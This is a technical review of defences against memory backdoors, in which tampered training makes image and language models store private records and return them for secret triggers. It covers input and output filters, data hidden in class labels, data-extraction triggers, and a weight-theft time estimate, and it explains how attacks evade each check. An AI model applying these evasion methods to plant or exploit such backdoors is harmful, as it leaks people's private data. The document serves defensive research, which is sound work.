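STRIP assumes that a trigger forces one fixed answer whatever else is in the image. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), which extends the method to several kinds of data, calls this the trigger's "input-agnostic characteristic". The extended method still needs only the model's outputs, so it doesn't have to examine the parameters or search for the trigger.

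A memory backdoor doesn't fit the assumption because it has thousands of answers. With 5,000 stored photographs, the model must distinguish 135,000 triggers. The main design numbers the images in Gray code, where consecutive numbers differ in only one digit, so the triggers for the same patch of two consecutive images differ in a single small square. Blending in a photograph that is bright in the wrong place could turn one trigger into another, or into a picture that the model tries to classify. The answers would then change from blend to blend, as they do for a clean image.

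Even a trigger that survived the blending might escape STRIP, which flags inputs with low entropy. If the owner computes entropy from the class probabilities for each blend, a returned patch scores high, at around 6.5 bits. If the owner counts only the top class for each blend, STRIP might catch the trigger. The top class would be the position of the brightest pixel in the patch, which would stay the same as long as the model kept returning the same patch.

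Luzon and colleagues expected that existing backdoor defences could probably reduce the threat from memory backdoors too. But they reported no test of STRIP, and the assumption it relies on gives good reason to doubt that it would work against memory backdoors.

### Filtering prompts

For language models, Luzon and colleagues recommend scanning each prompt for high-entropy strings that are not words, such as the hash (the eight-character code) in their own trigger, and removing them before the prompt reaches the model. The trigger's fixed phrase would remain, but it contains no number, so it would not identify which of 10,000 records the attacker wanted.

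Luzon and colleagues reported no test of this filter in the 2024 paper. They wrote that it should work "without significantly impacting legitimate users", but gave no count of the triggers it removes or the legitimate prompts it changes. The abstract of the NDSS version mentions no results for countermeasures, and the slides still show the same kind of trigger, without a filter. The recommendation is plausible for the published trigger, but has much weaker support than the image checks.

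Entropy alone is a poor way to tell random strings this short from English words. An eight-character string has at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per character, which it reaches when all its characters are different. The made-up hash "3f9a1c7e" reaches 3 bits, and so does the word "hospital". Many hashes use the sixteen hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f), and about 88% of eight-character hashes of this kind repeat at least one character and so score below "hospital". Entropy separates random text from English better when the strings are longer. For eight characters, the filter has to detect that the string isn't a word.

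Many legitimate strings aren't words either. Programmers paste variable names, file names and error codes into prompts. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, labels each change with a hash, which programmers usually shorten to seven or more characters. A filter would delete the hash from "Why did change 3f9a1c7e break the login page?", and the question would no longer identify the change. Removing a variable name from a program could make it meaningless. Outside programming, the filter could delete order numbers, chemical names or a surname that is missing from its dictionary.

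Companies that fine-tune models on private data probably have many such strings. Li and colleagues note that local fine-tuning datasets routinely contain personal identifiers and API keys, the secret codes that let one program use another's services. They describe these secrets as sparse and high-entropy, the same properties the filter looks for. If employees' prompts resemble the company's data, the filter will often delete legitimate text. Some of these deletions may be welcome, since an employee probably shouldn't paste a working key into a chatbot. But a customer service model will work less well if the filter deletes the order number from a complaint.

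An owner could narrow the filter to eight-character strings that follow the published phrase. That would hardly ever affect an honest customer, but it would stop only attackers who copied the trigger from the paper.

Replacing suspicious strings would probably do less damage than deleting them. The owner could swap each one for a random string of the same length, then put the original back in the answer. A question about a Git change would still make sense, but it would no longer contain the attacker's number. If the model had stored 10,000 records under hexadecimal hashes, a random replacement would match one of them about once in 430,000 attempts. Replacement wouldn't work when the characters themselves matter, such as when a customer asks the model to decode a string.

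A filter for a language model also has fewer chances to catch the extraction of each record than a check on a classifier, because a single answer can contain a whole record. If 5% of triggers pass a prompt filter, the attacker gets complete answers for about 500 of 10,000 records.

### Entropy in a language model's answers

More recent work measures the entropy of the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that triggers tend to collapse this entropy. A request for a poem about joy has many reasonable continuations, so the entropy is fairly high, but a trigger that forces a particular response leaves the model little choice. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a stretch of low entropy to detect attacks that make a language model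 produce specific malicious text.

Low entropy may be a better signal of memory backdoors than the one STRIP uses. A language model that recites a stored record word for word should be nearly certain of each next token, whichever of the thousands of records it is reciting. An owner could check for this without knowing the trigger or deleting anything from the prompt. In image classifiers the signal is reversed, because a stolen patch looks like extreme uncertainty.

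*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related scanner that tests the model itself instead of watching customers' queries. It looks for sleeper agents, which are language models with ordinary backdoors. These models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first tries to extract those examples. In a memory backdoor, the planted examples contain the private records, so a successful scan could reveal both the backdoor and the stored records.

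Output can also have low entropy for harmless reasons. A model is nearly certain of each next token when a customer asks for the text of a well-known software licence or a standard function for computing Fibonacci numbers. False alarms are therefore most likely in programming assistants, and the language-model backdoor of Luzon and colleagues worked best when the data were programming problems.

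## Can a trigger be made to look like ordinary input?

Triggers for photographs can already be made to look like ordinary input. The hidden trigger that Luzon and colleagues built passes the entropy check on the input, which assumes that a trigger changes an image's overall mix of brightness values. In the published version, however, hiding the trigger makes the attacker's copies worse. For text, this trade-off is probably much smaller, because a prompt needs very little information to identify a record.

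### What hiding costs in images

The table compares the two trigger designs on CIFAR-100.

| Model | Images stored | SSIM, overt trigger | SSIM, hidden trigger | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy, overt trigger | Accuracy, hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic convolutional network | 100 | 0.827 | 0.484 | 0.611 | 0.615 | 0.572 |
| VGG-16 | 200 | 0.719 | 0.202 | 0.652 | 0.633 | 0.385 |
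| Vision transformer | 2,000 | 0.977 | 0.685 | 0.714 | 0.619 | 0.613 |
| Vision transformer | 5,000 | 0.915 | 0.592 | 0.714 | 0.622 | 0.605 |

On the vision transformer, hiding the trigger makes the copies much worse, but the model's accuracy is almost the same as with the overt trigger, so the owner has no additional warning. On VGG-16 the attack fails completely, because the copies are useless and any owner would question an accuracy of 0.385. The hidden trigger also fails on the segmentation model for brain scans, possibly because those images have a higher resolution.

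Luzon and colleagues attribute the poor results to the marks, which are hard for convolutional layers to detect because each is a single pixel. Larger marks would fill the picture and reveal the trigger. The size of the marks explains the poor copies but probably not the loss of accuracy. With one-pixel squares in the overt trigger, VGG-16 also stored its photographs badly, yet its accuracy was 0.637. The photograph behind the marks is a more likely cause, because a network that can't detect the marks receives two similar photographs and has to return class scores for one and pixels for the other.

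### Is the cost fundamental?

An image has ample room for a number that identifies the trigger. Numbering the 135,000 triggers for 5,000 photographs takes only log₂ 135,000 ≈ 17 bits, less than a thousandth of the 24,576 bits in a CIFAR-100 photograph. The hard part is training the network to read the number.

Early triggers for ordinary backdoors were also easy to see. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues used visible patches. By 2021 other groups had replaced the patch with a slight warping of the whole image, or with a faint pattern that differed from one image to the next. These attacks worked on convolutional networks, so such networks can learn to react to changes that people don't notice.

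However, a signal strong enough for an ordinary backdoor could be too faint for a memory backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor, the network only has to detect the trigger. Even when the pattern differs for every image, all the patterns lead to the same wrong class. In a memory backdoor, the network also has to read a number from the trigger. If it read each of the 17 bits correctly 99% of the time, it would get a whole number right 84% of the time, but all 27 numbers for one photograph right only 1% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per bit, it would still fail on more than a third of photographs. These are rough estimates, because networks don't really read a number bit by bit.

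The drawback seems more likely to be a weakness of a first design than an unavoidable limit, though this is still a prediction. Even with a perfectly hidden trigger, the model's output would still have to pass the output check.

### How much information a text trigger needs

A trigger needs log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits to identify one of 10,000 records. An eight-character hexadecimal code carries 32 bits. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so an ordinary sentence of 60 letters carries about 60 bits and could also serve as a trigger. A filter that removes random-looking strings can miss such a sentence, because the model only needs to have learned which prompt belongs to which record.

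The spare bits make it unlikely that a customer will set off the backdoor by accident. If each of 10,000 trigger sentences carries 60 bits, an honest customer's sentence will match one of them about once in a hundred trillion tries. If the attacker used short, common phrases, customers would soon receive other people's records and complain. An attacker therefore wants sentences in an ordinary style that nobody else is likely to type.

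Luzon and colleagues didn't test such sentences. A language model could probably learn them, since fine-tuning largely teaches a model which text should follow which prompt.

### Filters that look for surprising words

The best-known filter for text triggers measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of words and p is the probability the model gives each word based on the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent text has low perplexity, and a word that doesn't belong raises it.

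Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*, used this to find triggers. Their filter removes one word at a time and measures how far the perplexity falls, using GPT-2, an older language model. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = PPL(whole sentence) − PPL(sentence without word i)

The filter scores each word by how much the sentence's perplexity falls when that word is removed, and it deletes every word whose score exceeds a limit. In the paper's example, "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger is "cf". Suppose the perplexity is 400 for the whole sentence, 80 without "cf" and 390 without "really". Then "cf" scores 320 and "really" scores 10, so with a limit between those scores, the filter deletes "cf" and keeps "really".

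Averaged over five attacks, several models and three datasets, the filter cut the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points and the models' accuracy by about one point. It removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean film review, but 71% of the reviews lost none. Accuracy was 90% on those reviews and about 82% on the rest, although Qi and colleagues say that wrongly removed words have little effect. Some of the gap in accuracy may exist because reviews with rare words are harder to classify anyway. But a single missing word probably matters more to someone asking a chatbot a precise question than to a program deciding whether a review is positive.

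The filter is designed to catch a trigger that is an extra word that doesn't fit the text. It works less well against whole sentences, because their words fit together and removing one may even make the text less fluent. On film reviews, a rare-word trigger and an inserted sentence both succeeded 100% of the time without the filter. With it, the rare word's success rate fell to 38%, but the sentence's fell only to 76%.

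Later triggers don't insert anything into the input. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that rephrases the whole input to fit a grammatical template, so the trigger is the sentence structure and there is no single odd word to remove.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as the trigger. ONION, a defence that deletes suspicious words, left the attack with a success rate of 90.5% even at its strictest setting. The rate fell slightly only because the deletions happened to make some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. Wen and colleagues regard the attack as detectable, since a defender who suspects length can send similar texts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour.

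Length alone would make a poor index for a memory backdoor. Prompts of up to 1,000 tokens have only 1,000 possible lengths, so length can encode at most 10 bits. The model may also not distinguish neighbouring lengths reliably. In one experiment, the model was supposed to reveal its hidden instructions once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, and reached 100% only at 67. Length could still act as a second condition, so that a trigger that specifies a record works only in a prompt of the right length.

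The most relevant test of ONION comes from Li and colleagues. Their tampered model code finds passwords and similar secrets during fine-tuning, numbers them and trains the model to return them. This is effectively a memory backdoor, although they do not call it one. After they adapted the trigger's format to ONION, the attack kept 99.89% of its success. ONION evaluates a word by its context, so a trigger that looks odd in one prompt can look normal in another. The simpler filter that Luzon and colleagues proposed ignores context and might still have removed the trigger, but Li and colleagues do not report testing it.

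### Stealing fine-tuning data with a plain English request

Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker is the publisher of an open model, used a whole instruction in plain English as the trigger.

Before release, the publisher trains the model on 5,000 ordinary examples, plus examples of a special instruction that asks for a training query beginning with a particular word. The model learns to repeat such a query, or to decline if there isn't one. A developer then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 private examples, either general instructions or a mixture that includes financial questions. When the publisher sends the special instruction to the finished service, the model returns the developer's queries instead of the publisher's. More than 99% of the private queries were not in the publisher's data, so the model must have learned them from the developer.

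The attack depends on a common setting in fine-tuning software. Several packages, including Hugging Face's widely used TRL, train the model by default to predict the user's query as well as the answer. As a result, the model memorises the queries, and the attacker can use the special instruction to extract them.

Instead of an index, the attacker has only the opening word, which many queries share. Zhang and colleagues found just 797 different opening words in 50,000 examples from a public dataset. An opening word therefore carries at most 9.6 bits of information, and considerably less in practice because a few words, such as "What", are very common. The attacker compensates by asking repeatedly, 2,000 times per word in the main experiment. With 50 words, recovering 5,000 queries takes up to 100,000 answers, whereas Luzon and colleagues' text trigger needs one answer per record.

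An attacker can easily guess the opening words, since the 50 most frequent ones in public datasets covered 88.5% of the general queries and 96.4% of the financial ones. The best recovery rate in this realistic setting was 76.3%. It rose to 94.9% for a model with 32 billion parameters when the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it. The backdoor didn't make the models worse at other tasks. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 71.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with and without it.

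The attacker recovers only the queries, but can get answers to them by sending them back to the service. Separating real queries from invented ones is harder. Trying more opening words found few additional queries and made the average answer less accurate.

The researchers then tested whether a developer could discover the backdoor by asking the fine-tuned model for its training queries in different words. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model and the general instructions.

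| Model | Instruction sent | Private queries recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | Developer's own wording | 4.6% |
| Backdoor with a plain English trigger | The trigger itself | 39.6% |
| Backdoor with a plain English trigger | Developer's own wording | 26.7% |
| Backdoor with a meaningless trigger | The trigger itself | 35.9% |
| Backdoor with a meaningless trigger | Developer's own wording | 6.2% |

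The test works if the trigger means roughly the same as the developer's request. It fails if the trigger has no such meaning, since 6.2% is hardly different from 4.6%. However, a perplexity filter is designed to catch meaningless instructions, while a filter that checks meaning could block the plain English trigger because it openly requests training data. Zhang and colleagues did not test either kind of filter. They argue that ONION doesn't apply because their trigger is a separate instruction rather than a word added to a normal input. This argument is good for the plain English trigger but weaker for the meaningless one.

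Fine-tuning with more passes through the data made the leak worse. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record, stopped the leak but cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. The effective measure with the smallest downside was to train the model only on the answers. Its answers to the special instruction then matched real queries less closely, on average, than those of a model with no backdoor.

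### What later studies found

The success rate depends heavily on the data. Li and colleagues tried the same method on random secrets such as API keys and recovered none, because a random string has no natural opening words to ask for.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) repeated the attack on mathematics and programming questions. They recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of the questions, although they also counted answers with small changes of wording. They trained for three passes instead of five, used different versions of the models, and collected about 40,000 answers per model. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

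Zhang and colleagues reported success on mathematics problems, but their figures for that dataset match those for the financial data to the last decimal, probably because of a copying error. Their differential privacy experiment provides separate evidence from mathematics problems. Without the protection, answers to the special instruction matched real queries by 50.9% on average. That figure measures how close each answer was to a real query, not how many queries the attacker recovered, so it doesn't contradict the low rates that Furukawa and Oprea found. The 76.3% is best read as what can happen with favourable data and many samples, rather than as a typical loss.

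Furukawa and Oprea also designed an attack that uses ordinary queries. The attacker contributes around 100 records to a crowdsourced dataset of 5,040, then asks the finished model for a question on a topic such as matrices. A teacher might send the same request, so an input filter has nothing unusual to detect. The attack raised the share of other people's questions that the model reproduced nearly word for word from 2.4% to 8.4% in the best case, but only from 1.2% to 1.3% in the worst. The attacker can choose a topic but not a specific record, because a choice among roughly 400 topics carries fewer than 9 bits, which is too few to identify one record in the dataset.

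Screening the contributed data didn't help much either. The best filter tested found 39% of the poisoned records, and 63% of the records it flagged were harmless. Training only on answers reduced the leak but didn't end it. This differs from Zhang and colleagues' result, perhaps because the poisoned records place questions where the answers normally go.

A defender can also search for a backdoor without guessing the trigger's wording. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test that starts with a generic prompt, such as "How are you?", and feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt. The conversation is meant to drift towards the model's training data. The test exposed hidden backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts. It may work less well on a memory backdoor, where each record has its own trigger and the conversation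 could easily miss all of them.

### Changing the input before the model reads it

An owner may be able to break a trigger without recognising it. For text, one method is back-translation, which changes a prompt's wording by translating it into another language and back. Another method rewrites the sentence with a different structure. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that the two methods removed a considerable number of triggers based on sentence structure.

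Both methods rely on the trigger being in the prompt's wording. They must preserve the prompt's meaning to keep the service useful, so a trigger that depends on meaning will often survive. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, the share of recovered queries fell from 39.6% to 26.7%, so about two thirds of the leak remained. Paraphrasing might also leave the published eight-character code intact, because a good paraphrase keeps names and reference numbers. That crude trigger could then survive a defence that stops subtler ones, and the owner would also need the prompt filter.

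Random paraphrasing also lets an attacker retry a prompt and get a different paraphrase. If paraphrasing breaks a trigger 90% of the time, an attacker who sends the same prompt 20 times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting the trigger through at least once. The owner can prevent this by always paraphrasing a given prompt the same way, but the attacker can then try small variations of the prompt.

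Paraphrasing prompts causes delays and mistakes for honest users. The owner has to run a second model on every prompt. Rewording can break program code, alter a quotation or drop a condition from a legal question. It also defeats the purpose of a request to correct grammar or count words. Paraphrasing therefore suits a customer service chatbot better than a programming assistant.

For images, the equivalent is to compress or shrink a picture before classifying it. Luzon and colleagues didn't test this, but it should damage their hidden trigger. If the owner averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, a single bright pixel of 1.0 among pixels of 0.4 becomes a block of 0.55, so most of the contrast disappears, and neighbouring marks run together. The 3 × 3 squares of the overt trigger would survive, because each square covers at least one whole block. The entropy check already detects that trigger,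 so the two defences complement each other.

Re-encoding works only if the number is hidden in fine detail that the model doesn't need for its main task. An attacker who expects the owner to shrink images could train the model on shrunken triggers or use coarser features that still look natural.

How much honest users lose from compression or averaging depends on their images. Many services already shrink large photographs, so a little more compression may do no harm. A CIFAR-100 photograph has only 1,024 pixels, and averaging leaves 256. In a medical scan, removing the fine detail that hides a trigger could also remove signs of a small tumour. A model's owner can measure the lost accuracy beforehand by re-encoding the test images and running the model on them, scoring the rare cases that matter most separately.

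## Can stored data leave through ordinary-looking answers?

If a trigger gets past every check on the input, a defender can still check the model's output. The output check that Luzon and colleagues proposed works on classifiers because a leaked image patch doesn't look like a set of class scores. That difference doesn't exist for language models or models that produce images, and an attacker can remove it from a classifier too, though this takes many more queries.

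### Models whose normal output is text or images

Zhang and colleagues, who recovered private queries from fine-tuned language models, measured how ordinary the stolen text looks. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q for the next word w:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

Zhang and colleagues compared what the model writes after "Please" in an answer with what follows "Please" in real training queries. Backdoor training lowered the divergence between the two sets from 0.61 to 0.11, where 0 means they are identical, so the answers contain little that a detector of unusual text could flag. The chatbot's answer is still odd because it reads like a customer's request, but a chatbot also writes requests when a teacher asks it for exam questions.

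Detection is more promising for a model that segments brain scans. Its normal output is a mask in which most pixels lie clearly inside or outside a region, while a scan has many shades of grey, so a check for intermediate values could probably tell them apart. That check would fail on a model that removes noise from scans, because its normal output is also a scan. The owner could instead compare that model's output with its input, since a cleaned scan should resemble the noisy one, while a stolen scan needn't resemble the trigger that retrieves it. Luzon and colleagues tested neither check.

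### Data hidden in class labels

Song and colleagues showed in 2017 that a classifier can leak images even if the attacker sees only the predicted class. Their training code adds artificial inputs to the training data and gives each a label that encodes a few bits of a stolen record. With four classes, cat could stand for 00, dog for 01, horse for 10 and bird for 11. The attacker later generates the same inputs, sends them to the trained model and turns the labels back into bits. The answers "dog" and "bird" give 0111, or 7, which could be the brightness of one pixel.

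Every answer is a normal class label, so checking individual answers reveals nothing unusual. The model's internal scores probably wouldn't help the owner either. The model is trained to predict each planted label confidently, so its scores have the low entropy of an ordinary classification.

Song and colleagues stored grey copies of the images and rounded 256 brightness levels to 16, so each pixel took 4 bits.

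| Main task | Classes | Bits per query | Queries per image | Images stored | Accuracy without storage | Accuracy with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from face photographs | 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 17 | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 2 | about 2,000 | 50 | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Identity from face photographs | over 500 | 4 | 2,500 | 44 | 90.1% | 86.4% |

The recovered pixels were off by an average of 8 to 11 brightness levels out of 255. Rounding alone causes an average error of 7.5 if the attacker restores each pixel to the bottom of its range, so the two models with more classes must have returned nearly every label correctly. The method also recovered the first 100 words of 79 newsgroup posts almost perfectly from a linear classifier that sorts posts into 20 categories. Storing this text lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

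Song and colleagues used conspicuous inputs, however. These were random noise or black images with a single bright pixel, and an input entropy check should catch both. Such inputs may not be necessary, since earlier work they cite found that networks can learn random labels for real photographs. A backdoor with natural inputs and normal labels would pass both entropy checks that Luzon and colleagues proposed. But it might harm performance on the main task more, because photographs with arbitrary labels contradict what the model is supposed to learn.

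### The price in queries

A label chosen from 100 classes carries at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. An uncompressed CIFAR-100 photograph has 24,576 bits, so it takes about 3,700 labels to transmit, compared with 27 queries when the service returns all its logits.

| What the service returns | Bits per query | Queries per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 logits, one 8-bit pixel in each | 800 | 27 (slightly less than the whole photograph) |
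| The top class and its probability, as a whole percentage | at most 13.3 | about 1,850 |
| The top class only | at most 6.64 | about 3,700 |
| The top class only, at the best rate in the 2017 experiments | 4 | 6,144 |

The last row is the most realistic for a label-only service. With over 500 classes, a label could in theory carry more than 8 bits, but Song and colleagues used only 4 because training failed to converge with finer labels. An attacker can use fewer queries by accepting a lower-quality image. A greyscale copy with 16 brightness levels takes 4,096 bits, which would need about 620 labels if each carried the theoretical maximum.

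Training may limit the attacker before the service does, because every query needs its own artificial training example. Storing 5,000 photographs in labels would take about 18.5 million examples, 370 times the number of real images in the CIFAR-100 training set. Few owners would overlook training that took hundreds of times longer than expected. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adding 98,000 artificial examples, about twice the number of real ones, reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. At 6.64 bits each, that many examples could hold only 26 uncompressed colour photographs. Larger models could hold more, but an attacker who hides data in labels would probably steal far fewer images than one who reads logits.

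Withholding logits and limiting queries are therefore worthwhile. If each customer may send 1,000 queries a day, an attacker who sees all the logits can extract 37 photographs a day, while one who sees only labels needs almost four days to extract one. Rounded percentages are a compromise for customers who need to know how confident the model is, because rounding removes the precision an attacker would use to estimate the logits from the probabilities.

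Query limits are much less effective for language models, where 1,000 queries can return 1,000 records. Such limits also don't protect short secrets. A label from 100 classes can encode two decimal digits, so an attacker can extract a 16-digit card number with eight queries and a yes-or-no diagnosis with one.

An attacker can also get around a limit by opening more accounts. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied a related problem, in which an intruder on a company's server smuggles out a model's weights inside ordinary answers to fake accounts. They estimate the number of days this takes as

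T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the stolen data in bits, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the number of bits each account receives per day, N the number of accounts, and s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the owner has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the intruder finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the time needed to steal 5,000 uncompressed CIFAR-100 photographs. An account that receives 1,000 labels a day extracts about 6,640 bits a day. One account would need 50 years, and 100 accounts would need about 185 days. If the owner has a 1% chance of noticing each day, an attacker with 100 accounts would finish unnoticed about 16% of the time. If the model returned all its logits, the same accounts would finish in less than a day and a half and would almost always go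 unnoticed.

These figures overstate the defence's effectiveness in one respect. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so they count catching the attacker halfway as a success. But a single medical scan is worth stealing on its own, and the owner can't recover whatever the attacker extracted before being noticed.

### Watching a customer's queries together

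Judging a customer's queries as a group can make even a weak check useful. On the vision transformer, Luzon and colleagues' input check had an AUC of only about 0.58 for a single hidden trigger, but even that weak signal adds up over many queries.

Suppose the scores of honest photographs and of triggers both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means lie d standard deviations apart. Then

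AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An AUC of 0.58 corresponds to d ≈ 0.29. If the queries are independent, averaging n scores shrinks the random variation by a factor of √n, so the separation grows to d√n.

| Queries from one customer | Separation in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 27 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.98 |
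| 1,000 | 9.0 | above 0.999999 |

At 1,000 queries, the owner could set the limit halfway between the two means and flag only about three in a million honest customers.

In practice the result would be worse. The assumption of normal distributions matters little, because averages of many scores are nearly normal anyway, but honest queries aren't independent. A customer who photographs products against a white wall will send a thousand images with unusually low entropy. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two queries from the same customer, the separation becomes

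d / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ is 0.01, 1,000 queries give a separation of 2.7 instead of 9. If ρ is 0.1, they give 0.9, and a million more queries would hardly change that. An owner can reduce the correlation by comparing customers only with others who send similar images, or with their own earlier queries if the account is old enough.

Splitting the queries across accounts weakens the evidence further. If the attacker spreads 1,000 triggers over 100 accounts, each account sends 10 and the separation per account is 0.9, even with full independence. With 1,000 accounts, it falls back to 0.29. Adding up the scores of all customers doesn't recover the signal. Among a million honest queries, 1,000 triggers shift the total by about 285 standard deviations of a single score, while chance typically shifts it by about 1,000. The owner therefore needs a way to link accounts, such as payment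 details, network addresses or the timing of queries.

An attacker who hides data in labels is more exposed to this kind of monitoring than one who reads logits. The attacker would need about 370 accounts to extract a single photograph at 10 queries per account. With a language model, 10 queries from one account can yield 10 complete records, so this monitoring protects text much less.

### Comparing answers with the training set

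Before sending out each answer, the owner of the training data can also compare it with that data. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger to do this. The check works only if the model returns records in a recognisable form, so it can't catch data hidden in labels, where the whole answer may be a single word such as "dog".

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocks exact copies of training text as a language model writes. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token and the nine before it appear as a run in the training set. If it finds a match, the model picks a different token. The filter stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. For an 800-gigabyte collection of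 text, the table took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes when it held only runs that occur repeatedly.

The smaller table works for accidental memorisation, because models mostly memorise text that occurs many times. It would be inadequate against a memory backdoor, because tampered training code can make a model memorise a record that occurs only once in the dataset by repeating it during training. Private datasets are usually small, so a table of every run is small too. For 10,000 records of 200 tokens each, it needs less than 4 megabytes at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

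The filter stops every exact match of ten tokens, but a copy can pass with as little as one token in ten changed. When the filter blocked a token, the models often slightly changed the spelling, spacing or punctuation and then continued with the memorised text. Many of the failures were lists of numbers, which is a concern for medical and financial records. Ippolito and colleagues also looked at GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that match public code for about 150 characters. With that option on, Copilot still produced memorised code with different capital letters or small errors.

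Ippolito and colleagues tested models that nobody had trained to get past a filter. In a memory backdoor, the attacker decides during training what the model will return, so the answer can take any form that the attacker can turn back into the record. Filters would therefore fail at least as badly against a memory backdoor as they did in those tests. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that extraction remains a risk in commercial models, despite the companies' efforts to keep training data out of answers.

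Newer filters give firmer guarantees about exact text. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes one that stores every 25-character string from a protected collection and merges overlapping matches, so 76 consecutive matches indicate a 100-character quotation. The filter finds every exact quotation of at least 25 characters. A card number or password on its own is usually shorter than that, and lowering the limit would flag more everyday phrases.

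Detecting near-copies requires a measure of similarity, and each measure misses certain kinds of copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two texts, and accepts up to five. Some clearly memorised passages exceeded this limit because their punctuation and formatting differed. A few outputs closely matched a passage other than the expected one in the same book, so an owner has to search the whole training set to find such matches.

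*INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, checked two datasets for overlap by splitting texts into runs of 13 words. It counted two texts as near-copies if they shared at least 80% of all the distinct runs in the two texts combined. This test is meant to ignore paraphrases, but it can also miss nearly exact copies of short records. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word text alters 13 of its 88 runs. The two versions then share 75 of 101 distinct runs, or 74%, so the filter misses the copy. An 800-word text could have six scattered changes and still count as a near-copy.

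Looser limits catch more copies but also flag more legitimate answers. A looser scan in *INFUSER* turned up matches that were only stock phrases from related textbook exercises. Ippolito and colleagues report that their filter didn't reduce performance, but they tested general models. A customer service chatbot is a harder case because its owner fine-tuned it to reuse approved wording. A match also doesn't prove that the model stored the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models could sometimes complete a text word for word even after researchers removed every training sequence that shared a run of tokens with it.

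Blocking an answer can itself leak information. If a customer suspects that a sentence is in the training set, gets the model to repeat it, and sees the service block the answer, the customer learns that the sentence is probably there.

Matching is more promising for segmentation models. The owner of the 3,000 brain scans could compute the SSIM between each output and every stored scan, and a normal mask should resemble none of them. For a model that outputs scans, the owner would first have to measure how similar two different patients' scans usually are.

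For text, an owner could avoid many of the false alarms by counting how many different records each customer's answers match, instead of blocking every match. An honest customer may receive the same approved paragraph many times, but an attacker who works through an index receives near-copies of hundreds of records. The count would distinguish them as long as the attacker uses few accounts and the stolen text still resembles the original.

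## Can stored data be found in the weights or removed from them?

An attacker who has the weights can bypass every check on queries and answers, so the stored data has to be found or destroyed before the model leaves the owner's systems. How hard this is depends mainly on how the data got into the weights. A little random noise can destroy a file written into the least significant bits of the parameters, but it does much less damage to records the model has learned to reproduce, which is how a memory backdoor stores data.

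### Data in the bits and data in the function

Changing the last 16 bits of a 32-bit parameter alters its value by less than 1%. An attacker can therefore overwrite those bits with a file, and the model works almost as before.

Even slight noise can corrupt such a file. Near 0.05, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁸ typically moves a parameter by a few steps and scrambles its last bits.

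Amit and colleagues compared the two kinds of storage by hiding 1,024 photographs in a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Three of the four methods they tested wrote the data directly into the parameters, and noise of 10⁻⁸ was enough to destroy the photographs without harming the main task. The fourth, their own Transpose attack, trains the model to draw the photographs when run backwards. The same noise hardly affected photographs stored this way. Noise a hundred thousand times larger (10⁻³) lowered their SSIM considerably but left them recognisable.

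A learned image resists noise in the weights because each pixel depends on many parameters, so small random errors largely cancel out. The class scores resist noise for the same reason, so it is hard to damage one without the other. Amit and colleagues found that enough noise removes the learned images but severely reduces performance on the main task. Their test predates the memory backdoor, which should resist noise about equally well because it also learns its images.

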